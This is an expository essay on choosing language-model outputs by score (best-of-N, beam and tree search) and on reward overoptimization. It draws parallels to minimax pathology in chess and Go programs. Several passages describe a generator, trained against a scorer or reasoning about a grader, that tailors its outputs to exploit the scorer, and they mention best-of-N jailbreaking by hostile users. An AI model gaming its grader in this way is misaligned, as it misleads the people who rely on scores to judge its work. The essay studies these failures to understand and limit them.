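# Selecting AI outputs by score when the generator or the user is adversarial

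## Choosing outputs by score, and who may work against the choice

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so entering the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers. Developers use this variation by running the model several times on one prompt, rating each answer with a second program, and showing the user only the highest-rated one. This doesn't change the model itself. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the term inference-time alignment for the general task of getting a good answer from an already trained model at the moment of use, with only an imperfect rating as a guide.

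The generator is the model that produces candidate answers, and the scorer is the program that rates them. A scorer may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer), a verifier that estimates whether a solution is correct, a second language model acting as judge, or a classifier that flags unsafe text. The scorer only estimates true quality, which is what the designer wants from an answer, including safety. Where a reliable check exists, such as a test suite for code or a known answer to an arithmetic problem, a developer can use it instead of a scorer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that early work on repeated sampling relied on such checks. Most real uses have no such check, so a learned scorer has become the standard substitute.

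### Best-of-N on one prompt

Best-of-N is the simplest selection rule and still one of the most widely used. It draws N answers independently from the generator, has the scorer rate each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. Suppose the designer has set N to 4 and a user asks how long cooked chicken keeps in the fridge. The usual advice is three to four days. The numbers below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

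| Draw | Answer | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Three to four days." | 6.1 | 7 |
| 2 | Three to four days, plus a reminder to chill it within two hours | 7.4 | 9 |
| 3 | A suggestion to ask a doctor, with no figure | 3.0 | 2 |
| 4 | "Up to ten days", under neat headings, with a made-up citation | 8.2 | 1 |

If the designer had stopped at one draw, the user would have got a decent answer. Two or three draws would have produced the best answer in the table. With four, the user gets advice that could make someone ill. The designer sees only the score column, where the winning score never drops as N goes up (6.1, 7.4, 7.4, 8.2). Draw 4 is an exploit, an output that the scorer rates highly although its true quality is low. Nobody planted it. This imaginary scorer gives credit for headings and citations, which usually accompany good answers but in this case appear in a bad one.

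The right-hand column is a convenience. Sriraman and Block point out that when people only compare pairs of answers, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering those comparisons imply. The ordering is enough to follow best-of-N, since the rule uses only the rank of the scores.

Designers raise N because good answers can be rare. If 2 per cent of a generator's answers to a hard question are excellent, the probability of getting at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent, with four draws and about 87 per cent with a hundred. The same calculation applies to an exploit that turns up 2 per cent of the time. The draws are independent, so a developer can run them all in parallel. The search budget is the computation this requires, N runs of the generator and N of the scorer. Best-of-N cannot return something the generator would never write. It shifts probability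 towards high-scoring outputs within the reference distribution, which is the generator's distribution over outputs before any selection.

### Filtering first, and scoring unfinished answers

Many systems use two scorers, one for safety and one for general quality. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies the typical arrangement, in which the system draws N answers, discards every answer whose safety score falls below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. If no answer passes, the system abstains. Because the filter runs first, the ranker scores only the answers that pass, including any that the filter wrongly let through. In the example above, a filter built to catch weapons advice and threats would pass all four answers about chicken.

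Another family of methods scores answers while they are still being written. A process reward model can rate a long solution to a mathematics problem after each step, and beam search uses those ratings to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. In the experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the search keeps four unfinished solutions at a time and generates 4, 8 or 12 possible next steps for each. The scorer ranks the resulting 16, 32 or 48 candidates, and the best four go on to the next round. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) keep k solutions, generate k continuations of each, and run the search for up to 24 steps. They stopped at k = 4 because, at that width, one subject with one random seed took about a week on a single graphics processor.

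Best-of-N is the special case of this scheme with one step and N branches, where the step is the whole answer. At the other extreme, the scorer can intervene at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) counts both as ways to steer a model without changing its weights. A scorer that rates finished answers judges the text the user will read, while one that rates partial answers has to predict how they will turn out.

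### How a game program picks a move

Programs that play board games have worked this way since long before language models. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) started from a method that would play perfectly but would take far too long to use. The method lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of the game, producing a branching diagram of positions called the game tree. A typical chess position offers about 30 moves, so a single move by each side leads to around a thousand positions, and a game of 40 moves to about 10¹²⁰ continuations. Shannon calculated that a machine examining a million continuations per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

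The program therefore has to stop early and estimate, using a rule called the evaluation function. Shannon's example adds up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the same total for the other side. He called the smaller coefficients rough guesses.

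With such a function in hand, the crudest program looks one move ahead and plays the move that leads to the highest value. A better one allows for the reply. Minimax is the procedure for doing so: White's choices maximize the evaluation, Black's minimize it, and the program works back from the last positions it has looked at to the present one. For one move each, White picks the move i that achieves

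$$\max_i \; \min_j \; f(P_{ij}),$$

where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, and f is the evaluation function. In Shannon's worked example White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to evaluate. The lowest values in the three groups are +1, −7 and −6. White plays the move worth +1, even if one of the other groups contains a much higher number, since Black would not allow the game to get there. A search to greater depth adds further layers of max and min before f comes in. This usually makes for stronger play, though not in every kind of game tree.

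Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, too many to go through layer by layer, and the strong programs use Monte Carlo tree search instead. It builds the tree unevenly, one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the part of the tree it has already built until it reaches a new position, adds that position and estimates its value. It then carries the estimate back up the path, updating an average and a counter at every position on the way. Early programs made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game; later ones ask a neural network. On the walk down, a common rule, given by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, is to follow the move j with the largest value of

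$$q_j + c\,\pi_j\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_j}.$$

Here q_j is the average result so far from passes through move j, for the player whose turn it is. The network's prior probability for the move is π_j, n counts the passes through the present position, n_j counts those that continued through move j, and c is a constant. The fraction shrinks as more passes go through a move, so the search also tries moves it has rarely visited, while most passes go through moves with good averages. When the budget runs out, the program typically plays the move with the highest n_j.

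Each pass is called a visit, and the search budget is the number of visits per move. The Go program KataGo searches using a single neural network, whose policy head proposes moves and whose value head estimates the chance of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

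### What corresponds to what

| Game program | Selection among model outputs |
|---|---|
| Current position | Prompt, plus any text written so far |
| Move | Candidate output, or next step of one |
| Policy head that proposes moves | Generator |
| Evaluation function or value head | Scorer |
| Depth, or visits per move | N, or the width and length of a beam search |
| Result of the game | True quality |
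| Opponent's reply | Nothing |

These pairings are inferences from how the procedures work and do not by themselves show that a result about chess or Go carries over to language models. The last row is the main reason for caution. Best-of-N only maximizes. It works like Shannon's crudest program, which looks one move ahead and takes the highest value, except that it chooses among the outputs the generator happened to draw rather than all legal moves. Minimax is protected because it alternates between two players and values each move by the worst reply the opponent could make. Even the tree searches built for language models leave out the opponent. Wei and colleagues describe them as single-agent versions of a method designed for play against an opponent, and as meant for a non-adversarial setting. Neither these searches nor best-of-N accounts for someone working against the scorer.

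Increasing N adds candidates without changing the scores of existing ones, whereas searching deeper changes the values of moves already under consideration, because the estimates now come from positions further on. Beam search and tree search over text do some of both, on a far smaller scale than in Go. For mathematics, Wei and colleagues list typical budgets of 16 to 128 simulations.

### Three cases

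Security researchers usually begin by listing what an attacker can do. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker plays one side of an ordinary game of Go and can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. KataGo does not change in response to the attacker. Selecting outputs by score requires a similar list, which differs a good deal depending on who, if anyone, is working against the scorer.

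Often nobody is working against the choice. A generator is indifferent to the scorer when neither its training nor its prompt has pushed it towards outputs that this particular scorer overrates. Such a generator has no information about where the scorer errs, and it does not adapt to scores, since every candidate is drawn from the same reference distribution. Much of the theory assumes this case. Huang and colleagues measure a scorer by its average squared error over answers drawn from the generator, and Dalal and colleagues model the error as random noise of the same size for every candidate. Exploits still occur, as in the fourth answer about chicken, but only by chance.

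A generator may instead have been trained to score well before selection begins. Wei and colleagues distinguish using a reward in search, where it guides work on a single problem without changing the model, from using it in reinforcement learning, where it permanently changes the model's weights. A model trained against the scorer that will later rank its outputs, or against one with similar weaknesses, can therefore produce exploits often, even before any selection. Selection can also contribute to this training, because developers use best-of-N and tree search to produce training data. This kind of generator controls the whole reference distribution, and so all N candidates. Its information about the scorer is whatever training left in its weights, and it need not be planning to exploit the scorer. It adapts only during training.

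A shaped generator is harder to deal with when it acts with intent. A model that can reason about how a grader will rate its answer could tailor each answer to the scorer, using any hints in the prompt. Independent sampling would offer little protection, because the model can repeat the same reasoning in every sample.

In the last case, the user writes prompts to cause harm. This user controls the prompt, and through it the distribution that all the candidates come from, but not the generator's weights, the scorer or N. Most such users see only the returned answer, never the scores, although someone with a downloaded copy of the scorer could learn much more. The user can also adapt while the system is running, by rewording a refused request and sending it again. The designer is then searching over outputs while the user searches over prompts. Wachi and colleagues hold the prompt fixed to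 study the designer's search alone, and contrast it with "best-of-N jailbreaking", a confusingly named attack in which the attacker makes the repeated attempts. For a hostile prompt, the output with the highest true quality may well be a refusal, which a scorer trained mainly on helpfulness could rate below a harmful answer. The cases can also combine, with a hostile prompt going to a generator already shaped to score well.

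In each case the scorer stays fixed while the designer can search more. With best-of-N, drawing more samples cannot lower the expected score of the returned answer, because extra draws never reduce the maximum, but the answer's true quality may fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which true quality falls while the score keeps rising. The remaining questions are when such a threshold exists and how far an adversarial generator or user can lower it.

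## When more samples lower true quality without any adversary

Best-of-N can return worse answers as N increases, even when the generator has no information about where the scorer errs and the user asks in good faith. To measure how much damage an adversary adds, we first need to know how much occurs without one.

### The winner's curse

When several companies bid for an item whose value they can only estimate, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the value most, and the winner overpays. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues find the same effect in best-of-N. A candidate may score highest because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and when there are many candidates, both usually contribute to the winner's score.

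Suppose the true quality of a generator's outputs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals quality plus an independent error with the same spread. On average, half of any candidate's lead over the mean score is then error. The best of 10 candidates has an expected score of 2.18 above the mean, of which 1.09 is quality. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. In this model, the winner's curse grows with more samples, so the score overstates the returned output's quality by more, but that quality still improves.

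More samples lower true quality only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse, on average, than some lower-scoring outputs. Scoring errors are quite likely among the top-scoring outputs, because a large N produces atypical outputs and the scorer was trained on few of those, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, gives examples: long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and repeated rare words that happen to trigger a high score.

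### Early measurements

Most later work starts from the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a "gold-standard" reward model and treated its ratings as true quality. They trained other scorers on its preferences, used those scorers to select outputs, and tracked the gold rating as the number of samples grew. The scorers' ratings kept rising, while the gold rating flattened and then fell.

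They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or how far the returned outputs had moved from the reference distribution. For best-of-N without tied scores, this equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.1 at N = 7 and 3.6 at N = 100. The gold rating at first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Larger generators gained less from selection than smaller ones, but their gold ratings peaked at about the same divergence.

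Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a divergence of K, the gain over a random draw grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

More search helps until the divergence reaches about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. After that, only more data helps. Since the divergence of best-of-N is roughly ln N, this suggests the useful N grows at most in proportion to M. The gain grows very slowly, as going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The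 rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

### A scorer that is wrong about the top 2 per cent

A small example shows how true quality can start to fall early. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of scores, so we can replace each score with its rank, from 0 to 1, among all the outputs the generator might produce. The scores of random draws are then uniformly distributed. Khalaf and colleagues make the same simplification. The highest of N scores has density N u^(N−1) at u, which concentrates near 1 as N grows.

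Now let true quality equal the score up to 0.98 and be 0 above it. The scorer is perfect on 98 per cent of outputs, and the remaining 2 per cent are exploits. Given two random outputs, it ranks them correctly about 96 per cent of the time. The expected true quality of the returned output is

$$\int_0^{0.98} u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du \;=\; \frac{N}{N+1}\,0.98^{\,N+1}.$$

The factor N/(N+1) is the quality we would get with a perfect scorer, and it rises towards 1 as N grows. The factor 0.98^(N+1) shrinks because every extra draw is another chance of an exploit.

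| N | Expected score | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4% | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 13% | 0.744 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 33% | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 64% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 87% | 0.13 |

Expected quality peaks at N = 7. Twenty draws do no better than two, and from N = 34 on the user would be better off with a single random answer. Going from N to N + 1 multiplies expected quality by 0.98 (N+1)²/(N(N+2)), which exceeds 1 only while N(N+2) is below 49. That holds for N = 6, where N(N+2) is 48, but fails for N = 7, where it is 63.

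By the same algebra, if a fraction ε of outputs are exploits and all of them rank at the top, true quality peaks near N = 1/√ε. If the scorer errs on one output in ten thousand, the peak is at about a hundred draws. If a generator aimed at exploits and raised their share to a quarter, the peak would fall to a single draw.

### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold for any selection method with one adjustable setting, such as N in best-of-N, where raising the setting increases both the expected score and the divergence from the reference distribution. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, expected true quality stays below its level at that value while the score keeps rising. They define the threshold as the largest such value, but every value past the peak also meets the condition, so the definition only makes sense with "smallest"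 in place of "largest". The threshold is then the value at which expected true quality peaks, which is 7 in the example.

Their first theorem states that expected true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point as the setting increases, provided three conditions hold. First, for any two scores, increasing the setting must raise the odds of the higher against the lower. Under best-of-N, the odds of u₂ against u₁ are (u₂/u₁)^(N−1), which increase with N when u₂ > u₁. Second, the relative rate at which an output gains probability as the setting increases must be higher for higher scores. For best-of-N, that rate is 1/N + ln u, which increases with u. Third, true quality must stay within fixed limits, as a rating from one to five stars does.

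The rate 1/N + ln u shows why true quality can rise and then fall as N grows. The rate is zero at u = e^(−1/N). As N increases, outputs that score above this point become more likely and outputs below it become less likely. At N = 7 the point is 0.87, so good outputs (0.87 to 0.98) and exploits both become more likely. By N = 50 it has reached 0.98, and from then on only exploits become more likely.

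However, the theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 for scores between 0.2 and 0.6 and between 0.97 and 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. This example meets every condition, yet expected quality under best-of-N is 0.42 at N = 1, 0.15 at N = 7, 0.39 at N = 60 and 0.05 at N = 300. It falls, rises and falls again, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a classical result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

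The conclusion does hold if true quality itself turns at most once as the score rises. A quality curve that rises and then falls crosses any horizontal line at most twice, first on the way up and then on the way down. Averaging under best-of-N cannot add crossings or reverse their order, and a curve of expected quality with two turns would do one or the other at some height. The 0.98 example meets this condition. A real scorer might not, if it has one kind of blind spot in the middle of its range and another at the top. In that case, a designer who sees quality dip at N = 10 cannot be sure that it will keep falling.

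With at most one turn, four patterns remain. Khalaf and colleagues name them monotonic improvement, reward hacking, reward grokking (after the late, sudden improvement that sometimes occurs in training) and immediate decline. Each has a simple example, in which u is the score:

| Pattern | True quality | N = 1 | N = 7 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | u | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
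| Gain, then loss | u up to 0.98, then 0 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Loss, then gain | 1 − u up to 0.98, then 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Immediate loss | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Khalaf and colleagues tell the patterns apart by checking whether quality is rising or falling at the lowest and highest scores. This test fails on the 0.98 example, where quality rises at the lowest scores and stays at 0 across the highest, so their table would list it under steady gain. Two other quantities are more reliable. One is the correlation between score and quality over the generator's outputs, because the second draw raises expected quality exactly when that correlation is positive. The other is the quality of the very highest-scoring outputs, which expected quality approaches as N grows without limit. A scorer can correlate well with quality overall and still give its highest scores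 to poor outputs, because those outputs are too few to affect the correlation much.

Khalaf and colleagues trained small scorers (44 million parameters) on the preferences of a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels made unreliable. They used these to score 12,600 outputs for each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. They also note that when a scorer disagrees with the larger model throughout, it is best not to select at all.

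### Right and wrong answers

For tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reach the same four patterns in a different way in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Best-of-N succeeds when the top-scoring right answer outscores the top-scoring wrong one. Going from one draw to two helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large N, typical answers no longer matter, and the outcome depends on whether right or wrong answers reach further into the highest scores.

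Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. Accuracy rises and then falls if the correct answers have the higher mean and the wrong answers the wider spread. The two maxima draw level at roughly

$$N^{*} = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

Yano and colleagues give this as an approximate crossover, not the exact best N. It is very sensitive to the spreads of the scores. With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, N* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, N* is about 3,000. Two scorers with similar accuracy on ordinary pairs can therefore have thresholds that differ by a factor of hundreds, and the scores that would reveal the difference are too rare to show up in a small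 test.

Even a scorer whose highest scores favour correct answers reduces failures more slowly than a reliable check. With a perfect check, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of samples, N, grows. Yano and colleagues show that with bell-curve scores, it shrinks only roughly as an inverse power of N.

### What average error implies

In practice nobody knows the full relation between score and quality, but a designer may know the scorer's average squared error, ε². Huang and colleagues study what can be concluded from that alone. They compare the returned output with a target, which is some other way of choosing outputs that does well on true quality. The regret is how far the returned output's expected quality falls below the target's.

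The regret also depends on coverage, C, which is how many times likelier an output is under the target than under the generator, averaged over the target's outputs. C is large when the target favours outputs that the generator rarely produces. For example, a target that picks at random from the best 1 per cent of the generator's outputs has C = 100. Huang and colleagues show that in the worst case every selection rule has a regret of at least ¼√(Cε²), however many outputs it draws. Drawing more outputs does not reveal whether the scorer is wrong about the rare ones.

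For best-of-N, once N is somewhat larger than C, they prove that the regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where R is the top of the quality scale. The fraction is the cost of not having drawn a good enough output yet, and more draws reduce it. The square root is the cost of believing the scorer. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times likelier than it was under the generator, so an error that is small on average over ordinary draws can weigh heavily on the output that wins.

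The best N balances the two sources of regret. If C and R stay fixed, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N's regret at that N shrinks as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower limit for all rules shrinks as ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly. They also construct cases in which regret grows like √(Nε²) as N rises, because the scorer's errors fall on outputs so improbable that best-of-N draws them only when N is large. In the 0.98 example, ε² is about 0.02, so at N = 50 the square root is close to 1, the full length of the scale, while the actual gap between expected score and expected quality is 0.63. The bound describes the worst scorer with a given average error, and most scorers will do better.

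However, a well-chosen N brings best-of-N close to the lower limit if no output is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the target as under the generator. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition when the target produces only right answers, each with probability proportional to how often the generator writes it.

Huang and colleagues also ran best-of-N with N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They used four generators, all small by present standards, and four scorers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw.

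| Generator | OASST scorer | Gemma scorer | Llama scorer | ArmoRM scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −6 | +4 | +12 | +13 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3 | +1 | +6 | +6 |
| Mistral-7B | −12 | +22 | +58 | +64 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4 | +11 | +27 | +30 |

With eight thousand draws, selecting with OASST, the smallest scorer, made every generator less accurate than no selection, although it had raised accuracy at smaller values of N. Selecting with ArmoRM, the largest, still helped at eight thousand. The score distributions for one of the problems suggest why. On that problem, ArmoRM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so more draws could only help. The budget and the problems were the same for every scorer, so the harm came from the scorer, and a large N does not by itself lower accuracy. A weak scorer does not always do harm either. On a set of college mathematics and chemistry questions,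 selecting with OASST raised the accuracy of Llama-3-3B by about 17 per cent, though with a wide margin of error.

Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to find the best N to stop at, particularly for a single prompt. A value tuned on average over many prompts will be too high for some and too low for others.

### Expected quality or win rate

In March 2026 Sriraman and Block, who also co-wrote the earlier paper, challenged the conclusion that best-of-N is inferior to other rules. They questioned the measures used in the earlier proofs, not the proofs' validity. People mostly judge open-ended answers by comparing pairs, so an expected numerical quality may mean little. Squared error is also an odd way to measure a scorer for best-of-N, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output wins.

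Sriraman and Block judge a selection rule by its win rate, the probability that the returned output is truly better than one random draw from the generator, with ties counting half. They judge the scorer by its pairwise error, roughly the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order. One part of best-of-N's regret grows in proportion to N times the pairwise error, up to a logarithmic factor, while another part shrinks as more draws bring the target's outputs within reach. They also prove a lower bound on regret for every selection rule, which best-of-N with the right N matches up to a logarithmic factor.

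The earlier paper's hard cases matter much less under win rate because they depend on rare outputs of exceptional quality. Missing one of these outputs greatly lowers expected quality but barely affects win rate, which counts a brilliant answer and one only slightly better than its competitor as one win each. For right-or-wrong tasks, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and Huang and colleagues had already found best-of-N close to optimal on those tasks.

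Win rate against a random draw also declines at large N. In the 0.98 example it is 0.50 at N = 1, 0.76 at N = 7, 0.36 at N = 50 and 0.14 at N = 100, so it peaks at the same N as expected quality and falls almost as far. Sriraman and Block say that best-of-N remains open to reward hacking, and both papers offer modified rules to prevent it. The optimality result applies when the designer already knows the right N.

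Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a bad answer is. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about expected quality. Suppose each exploit in the example does serious harm and has a true quality of −100 instead of 0. The outputs keep the same order, so the win rate doesn't change and seven draws still look best. But expected quality is now −1.5 with one draw and −12.4 with seven, so by that measure the designer should not select at all.

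## Why deeper game search can pick worse moves

Best-of-N picks worse outputs as N grows if the scorer gives its highest ratings to bad outputs. Looking further ahead can also make a game program less likely to choose a correct move, even if its evaluation function errs only at random. This is called search pathology.

Around 1980, two computer scientists, Dana Nau in the United States and Donald Beal in Britain, independently worked out how an evaluation function's errors change as minimax carries them up the tree. Both found that deeper search can make decisions less reliable. Programmers had long believed the opposite, with good reason, because chess and checkers programs played better the deeper they searched. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) described an infinite class of trees on which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal,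 1999) reprints a 1980 paper in which Beal had hoped to show that search reduces error. He found instead, in a result he called "disappointing", that search increased error slightly with every level.

### A game of cutting a board in half

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated the effect in a simple board game. Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, had invented the game to study the efficiency of search programs, not to produce this effect. Each square of the board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half with a vertical line and discards one half, then the other player does the same with a horizontal line, and they alternate until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1, and the opponent wins if it holds a 0. A four-by-four board lasts four moves.

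On a large board, the same player almost always has a forced win unless the proportion of 1s is a specific value. A position is lost for the player to move when both moves lead to positions the opponent can win. So if a share x of positions at one stage are lost for the player to move, the share one move earlier is (1 − x)². The two shares are equal at x = 0.382. A final square containing a 1 is lost for the player who would move next, so Nau put a 1 in each square with probability 0.382. At every stage, 38.2 per cent of positions are then lost for the player to move and 61.8 per cent are won.

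### How a small error rate grows

Beal's calculation covers any game of this shape, with two moves in each position and values independent of one another. The evaluation function mistakes a won position for a lost one, or the reverse, with a small probability e. Suppose the program looks one move ahead instead of evaluating the current position directly. There are three cases.

| The player's two moves | Share of positions | True value | Chance that the search gets it wrong |
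|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose | 0.382 | Lost | 2e |
| One wins, one loses | 0.472 | Won | e |
| Both win | 0.146 | Won | about 0 |

If both moves lose, the position looks won as soon as the program misjudges either of them. If only one move wins, the program goes wrong by misjudging that move. If both win, it would have to misjudge both, which has probability e² and is small enough to ignore. The average error after one level of search is therefore

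$$0.382 \times 2e + 0.472 \times e = 1.236\,e.$$

A shorter calculation gives the same factor. Misjudging one move changes the evaluation of the position only if the other move loses, which happens with probability 0.618. There are two moves to misjudge, so the factor is 2 × 0.618.

While errors are rare, each further level multiplies the error rate, averaged over won and lost positions, by the same factor. An error rate of 1 per cent becomes about 2.9 per cent after five levels and 8.3 per cent after ten. The factor rises with the number of moves per position. Beal gives 1.62 for five moves and 1.97 for ten, and his formula yields about 2.6 for thirty, the typical number in chess. Growth slows once errors are common. *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) follows the exact equations level by level and finds that the error approaches 0.5, which is no better than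 chance.

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) gives the exact error for each of the three cases: 1 − (1 − e)² when both moves lose, e(1 − e) when one wins, and e² when both win. Only the first exceeds e, so the damage occurs where both moves lose. Any game that both players can win must contain positions in which every move loses, so even chess has places where looking one move further raises the error. Looking a second move further may undo the harm. If the opponent has two winning replies to each losing move, an error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2 per cent over the two levels. Wilson and colleagues wrote a search program that tracks its estimated error and goes back to the direct evaluation wherever that is more reliable. On Pearl's game, this program did not get worse with depth, while ordinary minimax did, which supports the diagnosis.

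Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved that choices can also become random through ties. Suppose each position has two moves and an independent 50 per cent chance of receiving the evaluation function's highest possible value. A player who takes the larger of two values gets the highest one 75 per cent of the time. An opponent who takes the smaller of two such results still gets it 56 per cent of the time. After four levels the figure is 65 per cent, after six 77 per cent and after ten 98 per cent. By then nearly every move has the same value, and the program must pick one at random. This happens whenever the starting probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.382 for two moves per position but only 0.165 for ten. The theorem allows limited dependence between the values of neighbouring positions.

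### The same moves on a different board

Nau's program for Pearl's game evaluated a position by counting the 1s left on the board. He computed how often it would choose correctly when one move wins and the other loses, a choice a coin toss would get right half the time. He then changed how the board was filled, but kept the moves, the winning rule and the evaluation function the same. In this "incremental" version, he assigned +1 or −1 at random to every move in the game tree, added up the numbers along each path, and put a 1 in the final square if the total was positive. As a result, positions that share most of their history have similar prospects, as they usually do in chess.

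| Search depth | Pearl's game, 15 moves left | Incremental game, 14 moves left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.877 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.936 |
| 7 | 0.555 | 0.954 |
| 9 | 0.546 | 0.966 |
| 11 | 0.540 | 0.979 |
| 12 | 0.555 | 0.981 |
| 13 | 0.501 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 |

In Pearl's game, the chance of a correct choice falls almost steadily as the search deepens, with a brief recovery at depths 11 and 12. It becomes 1 once the search is deep enough to determine the game's outcome. In the incremental game, the chance rises with each increase in depth. The figures for Pearl's game are exact, and those for the incremental game come from 3,200 simulated games. Deeper search leads to worse choices in Pearl's game only when the game is long enough. With seven moves left, it raises the chance of a correct choice from 0.765 at depth 1 to 0.806 at depth 5.

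Deeper search picks worse moves here even though the evaluation function, counting 1s, becomes far more accurate towards the end of the game. Used directly on the two available moves, it picks the right one 59 per cent of the time with 15 moves left and 95 per cent with three. Each deeper search therefore starts from better estimates, but they do not improve fast enough to offset the growth of errors. In the small-error calculation above, the error rate would have to fall by about a fifth per level for the two to balance. Nau's 1983 paper cites a result by Pearl, who showed that for one class of games and a wide range of evaluation functions, the error has to fall by more than half with each level.

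### Why chess programs mostly escape

Nau and Beal both concluded that the early models ignored the similarity between neighbouring positions. Beal revised his model so that some groups of sibling positions all have the same value. With 16 moves per position, search starts to reduce errors once about 30 per cent of positions belong to such groups. When he set the model's parameters to match the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, deeper search was beneficial.

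Thirty years after the discovery, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, compared the main suspected causes in simulated game trees and in real games. According to the review by Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, three factors made pathology more likely and more severe:

- a high branching factor, meaning many moves per position;
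- low local similarity, meaning that positions close together in the tree have unrelated values;
- a coarse evaluation function, meaning one that can return only a few different values.

These factors interact. In Nau's 1983 simulations, for games with seven moves left and five options per move, searching to depth 5 instead of depth 1 lowered the share of correct choices from 0.594 to 0.538 in Pearl's game but raised it from 0.969 to 0.998 in the incremental game. Having many options therefore did no harm where related positions had related values. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* explains the role of coarseness. As minimax passes values up the tree, it discards low ones when it maximizes and high ones when it minimizes. If the evaluation function has few values, only two remain after some levels, and the search then behaves like Beal's win-or-loss model. A high branching factor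 speeds this up because each level keeps only one of the values below a position.

The problem also occurs in some real games. Zuckerman and colleagues report that between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions in two chess endgames were pathological, although deeper search helped in those endgames overall. In a simplified version of kalah, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, pathology persisted throughout the game when there were enough moves to choose from.

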